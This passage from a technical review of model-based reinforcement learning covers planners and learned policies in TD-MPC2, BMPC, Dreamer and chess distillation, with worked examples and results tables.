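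The practical reasons are stronger. A ten-step plan for 20 motors has 200 numbers to optimize, and scoring each sampled plan takes ten model predictions. Results with learned models also favor short predictions. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) got their best results in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* when they computed value targets from a single predicted step. They suspect that more steps would accumulate too much error, because their model was trained on three-step sequences with less weight on the later steps.

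### Where learned parts enter the planner

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), a widely used agent of this type, adds a learned value function Q and a learned policy p to MPC. Its other three networks are an encoder that produces a latent state, a dynamics model and a reward model. As in MuZero, the model does not reconstruct observations. MPPI plans in the latent space, taking some candidate sequences from the policy and the rest from its own sampling distribution, which starts from the previous plan shifted by one step. Q supplies the terminal value.

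TD-MPC2 used one set of hyperparameters for 104 simulated control tasks in four groups, and outperformed earlier methods overall in each group. Hansen and colleagues also trained single agents on 80 tasks, and the average score rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. All five networks in these agents, including the dynamics model, receive a learned code for the task, so giving the planner a new goal means finding a new code or retraining. After brief practice on ten new tasks, an agent already trained on 70 others scored about twice as high as one trained from scratch. The practice updated every network, so the result does not show which part of the agent carried over.

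### A value function for the wrong policy

Q learns from targets of the form

q = r + γ Q(z′, p(z′))

The reward r follows an action that the planner chose, but the next action in the formula comes from the policy p. Q therefore estimates the return if the policy takes over after one action, whereas the planner continues to choose actions when the agent runs. The difference matters little if the planner and the policy choose similar actions.

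Wang and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 with and without its planner and found that the learned policy alone did much worse on hard tasks. On Walker Run, where a two-legged figure has to run, the policy alone did about as well as the planner. On Humanoid Run and Dog Run, the planner performed well while the policy struggled to improve, so the planner's terminal values estimated the returns of a much weaker agent.

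Lin and colleagues compared the value estimates with the returns the policy actually earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a hopping robot with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 dimensions, they were 746% too high at a sliding task and 2,159% too high at running. An agent without a planner tends to correct such errors because it visits the states it overrates and observes their actual returns. A planner may steer the agent away from those states, so the training data never include them. Lin and colleagues show this with a six-state example. A planner that starts on the left always finds the reward of 10 and never visits an overrated state. When it starts on the right, the uncorrected estimate leads it to the wrong place.

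*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports underestimates rather than overestimates. It used TD-MPC2's value functions to evaluate the actions of a stronger policy on Dog Run. The value function trained without the planner greatly underestimated these actions and gave almost every episode the same value. The one trained with the planner underestimated them much less. The findings are compatible, since Lin and colleagues tested estimates for TD-MPC2's own weak policy, while *Dream-MPC* tested them for good actions that the agent may never have tried. In both cases, the value function was unreliable for behavior missing from its data, much as MuZero's model was.

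### Bringing the policy closer to the planner

Wang and colleagues' agent, BMPC, trains its policy to reproduce the planner's probability distribution over actions. To keep these targets fresh, it plans again for stored situations, as MuZero Reanalyze does, but for only 0.8% of training samples. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies and tasks, the policy performed almost as well alone as with the planner. On the suite's seven hardest tasks, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a fixed score, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2.

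Wang and colleagues gave TD-MPC2 a policy that imitates its planner. Performance did not improve when this policy only guided MPPI, but it did when the policy also supplied the actions in the value targets. Distillation can therefore help even an agent that always plans, by giving it terminal values that better reflect how it actually behaves.

Lin and colleagues use a milder correction, in which the policy still maximizes Q but is penalized for actions that the planner would have been unlikely to take. This reduced the overestimation and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid with hands. A variant that only imitated stored actions did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it.

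*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) argues that matching the policy to the planner solves only part of the problem. Its agent, PL-MPC, builds on Lin and colleagues' agent by training Q on several observed rewards at a time, lowering terminal values when its value networks disagree, and imitating successful episodes more strongly. The paper compares PL-MPC with several predecessors, including BOOM, which combines value maximization with imitation weighted by estimated value. The scores below are averages over training runs, with standard deviations. The first task is from the Control Suite and the others are from HumanoidBench.

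| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | BOOM | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog trot | 394 ± 184 | 953 ± 10 | 923 ± 8 | 899 ± 39 | 885 ± 78 |
| Walk | 891 ± 43 | 651 ± 34 | 928 ± 16 | 922 ± 8 | 911 ± 7 |
| Run | 196 ± 122 | 358 ± 152 | 596 ± 63 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Hurdle | 86 ± 26 | 165 ± 64 | 331 ± 45 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Balance (hard) | 102 ± 17 | 104 ± 23 | 102 ± 11 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |

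Imitation alone works better on some tasks than others. BMPC has the best score for the trotting dog but does worse than plain TD-MPC2 at humanoid walking. On the hard balancing task, all four earlier agents score about 100, so closing the gap between policy and planner made no difference there. PL-MPC's other changes raised the average to 387, but its runs varied so much that this figure is a rough guide at best.

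Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast World Planner*, examined how much planning an agent still needs when its policy imitates the planner. They extended BMPC so that its policy produces whole action sequences, and gave the planner 2, 4 or 8 rounds of refinement per decision. On Dog Run, performance still depended on the number of rounds. Fewer rounds during training also give the policy worse targets to imitate, so this result is consistent with BMPC's strong policy. Their own agent, SWAN, still plans at every step but trains its policy on an improved version of the planner's output. They report better results than comparable agents on 31 tasks with half as many rounds, and they ran SWAN on a four-legged robot at about 308 decisions per second.

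### Byravan and colleagues' locomotion experiments

*Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever et al., 2021) makes the most direct claim that a policy can absorb an MPC planner. The experiments simulated a four-legged "ant" with 8 degrees of freedom and a small humanoid robot, the OP3, with 20. Each body had to walk forward, walk backward and reach target poses. Whenever the agent reached a target pose, it got a new one from a set of thousands. The OP3's targets came from recordings of human movement.

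The agents received the reward function and learned only how the body moves. The model predicted quantities such as joint angles and velocities, and the program then calculated the target's position relative to the body. This separates the goal from the model more cleanly than TD-MPC2 does.

The first experiments used fixed components and no value function. The model was either the exact simulator or a network trained on a successful agent's data. The planner drew its candidate actions from a proposal distribution, which was either random noise or a network that imitated the successful agent without information about the target. The main planner, sequential Monte Carlo, simulates many sequences in parallel and repeatedly replaces poor ones with copies of good ones. These are its best average rewards:

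| Model | Proposal | Ant forward | Ant poses | OP3 backward | OP3 poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | Random | 0 | 197 | −14 | 9 |
| Simulator | Random | 717 | 378 | 10 | 11 |
| Learned | Random | 231 | 411 | −7 | 15 |
| No planning | Trained | 615 | 56 | 318 | 36 |
| Simulator | Trained | 1,064 | 373 | 472 | 178 |
| Learned | Trained | 1,177 | 420 | 473 | 170 |
| Successful agent, for comparison | – | about 1,580 | about 650 | about 570 | about 730 |

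Planning with random proposals was almost useless for the OP3, even with a perfect model. With trained proposals, the learned model did about as well as the simulator. Planning then raised the reward for OP3 poses from 36 to about 170, but the successful agent reached about 730. For each action, the planner used 60,000 model predictions, from 2,000 sequences of 30 steps. It accepts any model and reward, but within that budget it depended on a proposal that already contained much of the skill.

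Byravan and colleagues then trained agents from scratch, with a planner that used 250 sequences of 10 steps. The baseline was MPO, a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm. Adding the planner improved learning on the pose tasks, especially for the OP3, where the agent learned faster and ended with a higher reward. On the walking tasks, carefully tuned MPO was hard to beat. It solved ant walking in about 2,000 episodes, and planning helped mainly early in training. On the Control Suite, planning gave no advantage with a simple walker and only a small advantage with a humanoid.

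A learned terminal value helped on ant walking but reduced performance on OP3 poses. Byravan and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning one value function for so many goals. Agents that rely on a value function to shorten the horizon, like TD-MPC2, may have trouble where goals vary most.

In the transfer experiments, starting with a model already trained on the pose task barely sped up learning, even when the new task was the same pose task. Models transferred between walking and poses also helped little. These results were surprising because one would expect a model of a body to help with any task using that body. Even with a good model, the planner cannot find the first successful actions if the proposal never generates them. Transferring the proposal did speed up learning on the same task. It could hurt learning on a different task, because a proposal trained only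 on forward walking was too narrow for reaching poses, and one trained on poses was unlikely to generate backward walking.

### How far "without loss" extends

When agents combined the planner with MPO alone, the policy by itself did no better on the pose tasks than MPO without a planner, even though it had learned from the planner's better data. Byravan and colleagues then added behavioral cloning, which trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. With this addition, the policy by itself matched or outperformed the agent that planned, and they conclude that distillation is possible "without any loss of performance."

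However, the comparison agent took each action from either the planner or the policy, with equal probability. The result therefore shows only that the policy did no worse than planning half the time with 250 short sequences. In several of the comparisons, the policy used its average action while the other agent's actions included random variation for exploration, which probably favored the policy a little.

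The policy also kept learning from rewards through MPO instead of only imitating the planner. This may be why it could outperform the planner, and imitation alone might not have been enough. BMPC provides some independent support for the result, because its policy came close to its planner by imitation on a different set of tasks. TD-MPC2 shows that training on a planner's data doesn't automatically produce this result, and MuZero's much weaker play in Go without search shows that imitation doesn't always suffice either.

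Planning for locomotion may be unusually easy to distill into a policy. A gait repeats, so the policy practices similar situations thousands of times, and a short plan adds little once the policy is good. Go, by contrast, produces new positions in every game. The pose task has more variety than locomotion, but the policy receives the target as an input and trains on thousands of targets, so it can succeed on another target by interpolating.

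Byravan and colleagues tested the policies on the same tasks used to train them, so the equal scores give little evidence of how well a policy performs after the reward or the body changes.

### Explicit MPC as an exact case

When the model is linear, the cost is quadratic and the constraints are linear, the best action is a piecewise linear function of the state, so engineers can store the planner's answers exactly. Explicit MPC computes this function in advance. It divides the possible states into regions and stores a linear formula for each. The controller then only has to find the region containing the current state and apply its formula.

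The cart meets these conditions. For a three-step plan, the regions to the right of the target are:

| Distance from target | Moves at the 1-meter limit | First move |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.625 m | none | −0.615x |
| 1.625 to 2.667 m | first | −1 |
| 2.667 to 4 m | first and second | −1 |
| over 4 m | all three | −1 |

The left side mirrors this, and the middle region spans the target, which makes seven regions. A plan of N steps has 2N + 1 regions. The upper bound for the general case is much higher, because each move can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which allows 3ᴺ combinations for one motor and 3ᵐᴺ for m motors.

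The number of motors is the bigger problem. If a machine consists of m independent carts, every region of one can occur with every region of the others, for exactly (2N + 1)ᵐ regions:

| Steps in the plan | 1 cart | 2 carts | 8 carts | 20 carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 6,561 | 3.5 billion |
| 3 | 7 | 49 | 5.8 million | 8.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 21 | 441 | 38 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

Twenty independent carts could be controlled with 20 separate tables of seven rows each, but a robot's joints affect one another, so its controller cannot be split this way. Merging regions with the same first move reduces each cart to three regions, but a joint table for 20 carts would still have to cover 3.5 billion combinations. A neural policy avoids the table by approximating the function, but it loses the guarantee. The exact method would not apply directly to the OP3 anyway, because the robot's dynamics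 are not linear.

Like the delivery robot's stored policy, an exact control law can become outdated. It still works if the cart's target moves, because its formulas use the distance to the target, just as Byravan and colleagues' policy receives the target pose. But if a weaker motor reduces the cart's movement limit to half a meter, the online planner needs only one number changed, while the stored law has the wrong boundaries and commands moves the cart can no longer make.

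## Dreamer and policies trained on imagined experience

BMPC's policy learns by copying a planner, but a policy can also learn from a world model without a planner. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its policy on what the researchers call imagined trajectories, which its world model generates. The policy learns to favor actions that lead to high predicted rewards.

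Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, had a similar latent world model but no policy network. It chose every action by model-predictive control (MPC), using the cross-entropy method (CEM) for the search. Dreamer replaced this search with a learned policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) names PlaNet as one of three earlier systems with world models accurate enough for planning from pixels.

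### The training loop

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Besides the world model, it has an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is the value function. All of them train while the agent is still gathering experience:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
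2. The world model trains on stored sequences.
3. Starting from states in those sequences, the actor and the world model generate imagined trajectories with a horizon of 16 steps. The actor picks each action, and the model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues.
4. The program computes a return for each imagined state from the predicted rewards and the critic's values.
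5. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor makes an action more likely if the return exceeded the critic's value and less likely if it fell short.

The latent state consists of h, a running memory, and z, a description of the current moment:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ), with an observation xₜ

ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ), without an observation

The symbol ~ means sampling from a probability distribution. In the real environment, an encoder q computes z from the memory and the latest observation. An imagined trajectory has no observations, so a dynamics predictor p predicts z from the memory alone. Training moves the predictor's output toward the encoder's. It also moves the encoder's output toward the predictor's, with a tenth of the weight, which makes the latent states easier to predict.

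DreamerV3 also trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from h and z. MuZero and TD-MPC2 don't reconstruct observations, so Dreamer's latent state is more likely to keep details that the current reward does not depend on. *MuDreamer* (2024) is a variant of Dreamer that learns without reconstruction.

### One imagined trajectory

For each imagined state, Dreamer computes a λ-return, working backward from the end of the trajectory:

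Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

R_T = v_T

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's value, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The published formula writes vₜ, but the standard definition uses the value of the state after the action. λ controls how much the return relies on later predicted rewards instead of the critic's value for the next state.

Suppose the delivery robot works in a larger building and imagines going through three corridors, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The imagined trajectory ends before the robot reaches its destination.

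| State | Predicted reward | Critic's value | Return | Return minus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 4 | 3.84 | −0.16 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 | 4.75 | −1.25 |
| 3 | −1 | 7 | 8.00 | +1.00 |
| 4 | – | 10 | 10.00 | – |

The last state's return is the critic's value, 10. The return for state 3 is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. For state 2, it is −2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 8) = 4.75, and for state 1, it is −1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.75) = 3.84. The actor therefore becomes more likely to repeat the third action and less likely to repeat the second, while the probability of the first hardly changes. With λ = 0, the return for state 1 would be 4.40, based on one reward and the critic's value for state 2. With λ = 1, it would be 3.68, based on all three rewards and the critic's value for state 4.

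Each imagined trajectory contains only one action per state, so Dreamer compares the outcome with the critic's prediction rather than with the outcomes of alternative actions, as a search would. The policy improves because the actor samples different actions over many trajectories, and the better ones gradually become more likely.

Dreamer relies on its critic for much of its estimate of long-term reward. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, which halves a reward's weight about every 231 steps. If rewards were constant, the 16 steps of an imagined rollout would account for less than 5% of the total return, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on stored real sequences, with 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones, to improve its value estimates where rewards are hard to predict.

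### What the world model does when the agent acts

Once DreamerV3 returns to the real environment, it samples actions from the actor without any lookahead. Only part of the world model is still needed:

| Part | During imagination | During real action |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | provides starting states | interprets each observation |
| Memory update | carries h forward | carries h forward |
| Dynamics predictor | fills in z | no role |
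| Reward and continuation predictors | supply r and c | no role |
| Critic | supplies v | no role |
| Actor | picks imagined actions | picks the real action |

The world model still maintains the latent state. If the robot passed a closed door, h can retain that fact after the door is out of view. The actor takes h and z as input, so it cannot run without this part of the model. Dreamer therefore fits the definition of background planning only if "consulting the model" means using it to predict what an action would lead to. The memory update uses the action the agent has already taken, and the agent does not predict the results of actions it might take next.

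PlaNet did make such predictions, but it needed much more computation per decision. A CEM search with 1,000 candidate plans of 12 steps and 10 rounds of refinement needs 120,000 model predictions, while Dreamer needs one encoder pass, one memory update and one actor pass. PlaNet also had no critic, so it ignored rewards beyond the end of its plans. Hamrick and colleagues note that decision-time methods often adapt quickly to new scenarios but may be inadequate where rewards are sparse and the agent must reason far ahead. Dreamer's critic addresses the problem of distant rewards, but so does TD-MPC2's terminal value, and TD-MPC2 still plans at every step. An advantage for Dreamer over PlaNet would therefore not show that planning in advance is better, because Dreamer both changed when planning happens and added a value function.

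### DreamerV3's results

DreamerV2 applied the method to Atari games and replaced the first Dreamer's continuous latent variables with discrete ones. DreamerV3 added techniques for handling rewards of very different sizes. One divides the actor's learning signal by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns, if that range is greater than 1. With a range of 5, for example, the +1.00 in the robot's trajectory would count as 0.2.

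These techniques allowed Hafner and colleagues to use one configuration for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including robot control, Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. Overall, DreamerV3 outperformed methods specialized for particular domains and substantially outperformed PPO, a widely used algorithm without a world model. Larger versions scored higher and needed less interaction to solve a task.

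DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to learn from scratch to collect diamonds in Minecraft, without human data or a curriculum of easier tasks. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) repeated this claim in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. Finding a diamond requires many steps, such as gathering materials and making tools, with few rewards along the way. The other algorithms in the comparison got no further than an iron pickaxe.

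Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 discovers diamonds "reliably," while *TransDreamerV3* (2025) counters that it solves the task only occasionally. Both can be true, because Hafner and colleagues counted the trained agents that discovered a diamond, and an agent can do so while failing in most episodes. *TransDreamerV3* suggests that the latent model's limited long-term memory may cause the failures.

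DreamerV3 remains a common reference point, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes it as representative of agents with latent world models. DreamerV3's headline results compare it with other learning algorithms, so they do not show how a search through its own world model would have performed.

### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 learns from recordings alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* used 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors, which OpenAI had collected for an earlier agent called VPT. Training has three phases:

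1. A world model with about 2 billion parameters learns to predict video from past frames and actions.
2. Small networks attached to the model learn to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. The predicted actions form an initial policy that imitates the players.
3. The policy practices in imagined trajectories. Only the policy and value networks change in this phase, and a penalty discourages the policy from moving too far from its imitation of the players.

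In phase 3, the actor uses only the sign of the difference between return and value. In the robot's trajectory, differences of −0.16 and −1.25 would count equally against the corresponding actions. This treats tasks with large and small rewards the same way.

Dreamer 4's experiments differ so much from DreamerV3's that their success rates are not comparable:

| Agent | Image size | Controls | Contractor play | Web video | Online play |
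|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 64×64, plus inventory | keyboard, camera, simplified crafting | none | none | 1,400 hours |
| VPT, imitation only | 128×128 | keyboard, mouse | 2,500 hours | 270,000 hours | none |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 128×128 | keyboard, mouse | 2,500 hours | 270,000 hours | 194,000 hours |
| Dreamer 4 | 360×640 | keyboard, mouse | 2,500 hours | none | none |

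Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. VPT without online play regularly obtained only sticks, in 53% of episodes. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, but it did so in only seven episodes, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%.

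Comparing the agent's policy before and after practice in imagination is more informative about planning in advance. The policy from phase 2 already benefits from the world model's internal representations, and it outperformed the policy built on Gemma 3. Practice in imagination then raised success rates further and shortened the time to each milestone, with larger gains on harder milestones. The world model thus helps both by providing better representations and by letting the policy practice inside it.

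The Dreamer 4 agent did not work out the overall plan for finding a diamond. During the tests, it followed a fixed sequence of prompts, one for each task. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond, but Dreamer 4's world model uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context. The model also makes mistakes about the inventory. However, human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, compared with 5 in the best competing model, so it is accurate enough for many short activities.

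*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that has since been updated, calls Dreamer 4 the most recent variant and says its world model is slower to sample from than earlier ones. The model generates 21 frames per second on one high-end processor, while the game runs at 20 actions per second. Comparing 100 plans of 16 steps would take 1,600 frames, or 76 seconds if the processor generated them one after another. Parallel generation would reduce the delay, but searching before every action would still be difficult.

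### When the reward or the dynamics change

Suppose the delivery robot is a Dreamer agent and its parcels must now go to H. Its model of the corridors is still correct, but its reward predictor, critic and actor all reflect deliveries to G. The first step is to retrain the reward predictor or replace it with a formula for the new reward. The critic and actor can then retrain on imagined trajectories, possibly without any new real experience. Until they do, the robot keeps going to G. PlaNet would need only the new reward predictor, and its next plan would lead to H.

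If a corridor closes instead, the robot first needs real experience of the closure so that the world model can learn the new dynamics. The actor and critic then retrain inside the corrected model. If they retrain before the model is corrected, they train on routes that no longer exist.

| Change | World model's dynamics | Reward predictor | Critic and actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward | reuse | retrain or replace | retrain in imagination |
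| New dynamics | retrain on real experience | usually reuse | retrain after the model |

Even if Dreamer's model is reused for a task that differs only in its reward, the model, like MuZero's, may be inaccurate for behavior that the old policy avoided. If the new task also ends episodes under different conditions, the continuation predictor needs retraining too.

Dreamer 4 separates the task from the dynamics more deliberately. The policy and reward networks receive a task label and can read the world model's internal state, but the world model cannot read theirs, so the task can affect predicted events only through the agent's actions. Switching among the 20 trained tasks requires only changing the task label, but a task outside that set requires reward labels and further policy training.

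A world model can also learn to predict the effects of actions in settings where its training data has video but no recorded actions. In one experiment, Dreamer 4's model was trained on video from all parts of Minecraft, but with actions only for the Overworld, the game's main setting. In the other two settings, which look very different, it achieved 76% of the benefit of full action data on one measure of image accuracy and 80% on another. The experiment tested the model's predictions, not whether a policy would carry over equally well.

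### Alver and Precup's comparison

To test whether the timing of planning itself matters, researchers have to keep the rest of the agent the same. Alver and Precup attempted this in *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings*, a revised version of their study that adds theoretical results and compares more fairly matched pairs of agents.

In this version of the theory, a model is value equivalent, and so good enough for planning, if every policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. If both agents' models meet this condition and both agents plan to an optimum, their final policies must earn the same return. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it also holds after a change of task, once both agents have learned value-equivalent models of the new one. The theory does not predict which agent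 will reach that return faster.

The classical agents store their values and models in tables. The decision-time agent simulates 50 episodes before each action, and the background agent, Dyna-Q, uses simulated experience to update its stored values 100 times per step. The two agents performed equally well in a small gridworld, both before and after the goal moved. In the earlier version of the study, Dyna-Q overtook the decision-time agent, but the decision-time agent simulated a fixed policy. In the revised version, that policy improves with experience. Their equal performance in the revised version supports the view that the earlier difference came from how much each agent planned.

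The modern agents use neural networks with the same architecture. Deep MPC searches five steps ahead before each action and trains its value function only on real experience. Deep Dyna-Q acts directly on its value function, which it trains on equal amounts of real and simulated experience. Alver and Precup tested both in grids where the agent must reach a goal and, in some grids, avoid lava.

| Setting | What changed | Result |
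|---|---|---|
| Regular training | nothing (four types of grid) | deep MPC matched or beat deep Dyna-Q |
| Adaptation | further training on transposed grids | deep MPC did better before and after the change |
| Generalization | transposed grids with more or less lava, no further training | deep MPC did significantly better on all of them |

Alver and Precup attribute deep Dyna-Q's weaker results in training to the bad experience its model simulates early on, while the model is still inaccurate. The problem returns when the task changes, because the model keeps producing experience of the old task until it adapts. The same model errors can affect deep MPC's search, but only for the current decision.

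Deep MPC kept its lead in some grids even after deep Dyna-Q's model had become value equivalent, so bad simulated experience may not fully explain that lead. The early errors may have done lasting damage to the value function. Filtering out unrealistic predictions is one possible remedy. Zhao trained an evaluator to reject infeasible states proposed by a model, and reports significant improvements in several kinds of planning agents.

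The comparison does not include Dreamer. Alver and Precup consider their background agent similar to DreamerV2 in most important respects, but they let it train on simulated experience from the start. DreamerV2 first trains its world model for a while, which they acknowledge could reduce or even prevent the harm. Deep Dyna-Q also simulates single steps, whereas Dreamer trains a separate actor on longer trajectories. They measured only returns and left computing time and data efficiency for later work, so their results do not reflect the smaller amount of computation that background planning needs for each decision.

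Dreamer 4 largely avoids the problem of early errors because it finishes training its world model before training the policy inside it. The generalization results are harder to dismiss, because an agent that does not search cannot use its model to improve its choice in a situation its policy handles badly, however good the model was during training.

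## Chess networks that play without search

Alver and Precup compared separately trained agents on small grids. Board games allow a more direct test, because a program such as AlphaZero can play with or without search using the same network. The drop in strength without search shows how much of the search's benefit the network has not learned to reproduce. Researchers have also trained chess networks on the results of searches that the networks do not run themselves.

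### Expert iteration

AlphaZero's network learns from the program's own searches through expert iteration, a method that also trains MuZero. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the method and applied it to the board game Hex, with a tree search as the expert and a neural network as the apprentice. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, in which an agent repeatedly evaluates its policy and improves it. Expert iteration uses a tree search for the improvement step, which lets it look several moves ahead instead of the usual one.

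AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned Go this way from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the loop. The program played against itself with 1,600 simulations per move. As in MuZero, the policy targets π came from the search's visit counts and the value target z from the result of the game, which is 1 if the player to move won and −1 otherwise. Training reduced this loss:

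loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value estimate, p(a) is its probability for move a, and the last term penalizes large network weights θ.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 320, 1,200 and 80 times. The targets are then 20%, 75% and 5%. The policy part of the loss is 1.12, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network matched the targets. After training, a search of a similar position gives the second move more weight from the start, so it can use more of its simulations on the opponent's replies to that move.

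Over many rounds of search and training, the network can learn consequences that are too far ahead for a single search to find. If each search looks three moves ahead and the network learns to recognize positions that are won in three moves, a later search that reaches one of them finds a win six moves away. The next round can extend this to nine. In practice, the network recognizes such positions imperfectly, and its mistakes can also spread from one round to the next.

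The loop would have nothing more to teach if the search always returned the network's own probabilities. AlphaGo Zero was nowhere near that point. Silver and colleagues trained its final version for 40 days, on 29 million games, and then entered the network in a tournament as a separate player that always chose its most probable move. They reported the results as Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points predicts an average score of

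1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw worth half a point. A 200-point lead predicts a score of 76%.

AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move, and its network alone had a rating of 3,055. Training had therefore made a single network evaluation almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used both a network and search to beat the European champion in 2015 and was rated 3,144. But the gap of 2,130 points implies that the network would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. Nobody can check this directly, because ratings this far apart depend on results against programs of intermediate strength.

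### Stockfish as a fixed teacher

AlphaZero's teacher changes along with its network. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) instead used a fixed teacher, Stockfish 16, a chess engine with a conventional tree search and a small, fast neural network. They collected 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. The dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to compute.

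Stockfish gives its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts a score of x centipawns into a win percentage:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368x))

An advantage of one pawn corresponds to a win percentage of 59%, and an advantage of three pawns corresponds to 75%. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the right bin from a position and a candidate move. To play, the agent scores every legal move and chooses the one with the highest expected win percentage.

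The study compared three sizes of transformer with AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. "Policy only" means playing the network's most probable move. "Value only" means evaluating the position after each legal move and playing the move with the best evaluation. The tournament ratings come from 400 games between each pair of agents.

| Agent | Lookahead | Tournament rating | Lichess, against bots | Lichess, against humans | Puzzles solved |
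|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | none | 2,025 | 2,054 | – | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | none | 2,259 | 2,156 | – | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | none | 2,299 | 2,299 | 2,895 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | none | 1,777 | – | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | one move | 1,992 | – | – | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | tree search | 2,470 | – | – | 95.6% |
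| Leela, policy only | none | 2,292 | 2,224 | – | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | one move | 2,418 | 2,318 | – | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | tree search | 2,858 | 2,620 | – | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | tree search | 2,711 | 2,713 | – | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | tree search | 2,935 | 2,940 | – | 100.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model | none | – | 1,755 | – | 66.5% |

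The largest transformer played about as well as Leela's policy network and better than AlphaZero's network in either form. Memorization cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data and almost every new game soon reaches an unfamiliar position.

The transformer was still rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 9%. That version was handicapped because it had to spend as much time on bad moves as on good ones. When Stockfish could divide about the same total time freely among the moves, its rating was 224 points higher.

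Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn a good approximation of Stockfish's search but that perfect distillation has not yet been achieved. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling the size from there added only 40. They leave open whether still larger networks would close the gap or whether a different design is necessary. A better teacher may not be enough, since giving Stockfish ten times as long per move left a 9-million-parameter network's puzzle accuracy about the same, at 83.3% instead of 84.0%.

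### One network with ratings of 2,299 and 2,895

An Elo rating describes a player's results against a particular group of opponents. The 270-million-parameter transformer earned a rating of 2,895 in 174 games against people on Lichess and 2,299 in 228 games against bots. Ruoss and colleagues then set its tournament rating to 2,299, so its bot and tournament ratings match by construction.

The researchers offer three explanations for why the transformer's rating is almost 600 points lower against bots than against people. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may no longer be on the same scale. People tend to resign when they are losing badly, while bots play on, and the transformer sometimes fails to win from a winning position. Finally, the transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots may exploit more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed its games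 traced most of its losses against bots to one blunder in each game.

Comparing ratings from different scales can make the transformer look stronger than its teacher. Its rating of 2,895 is 184 points above the teacher's tournament rating, but it is rated 412 points below the teacher when both play in the same tournament. Ratings can differ even when they share a fixed point. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives AlphaZero's policy network a rating of 1,620, taken from an earlier version of the ChessBench study. The current version gives 1,777, although both versions set the largest transformer at 2,299.

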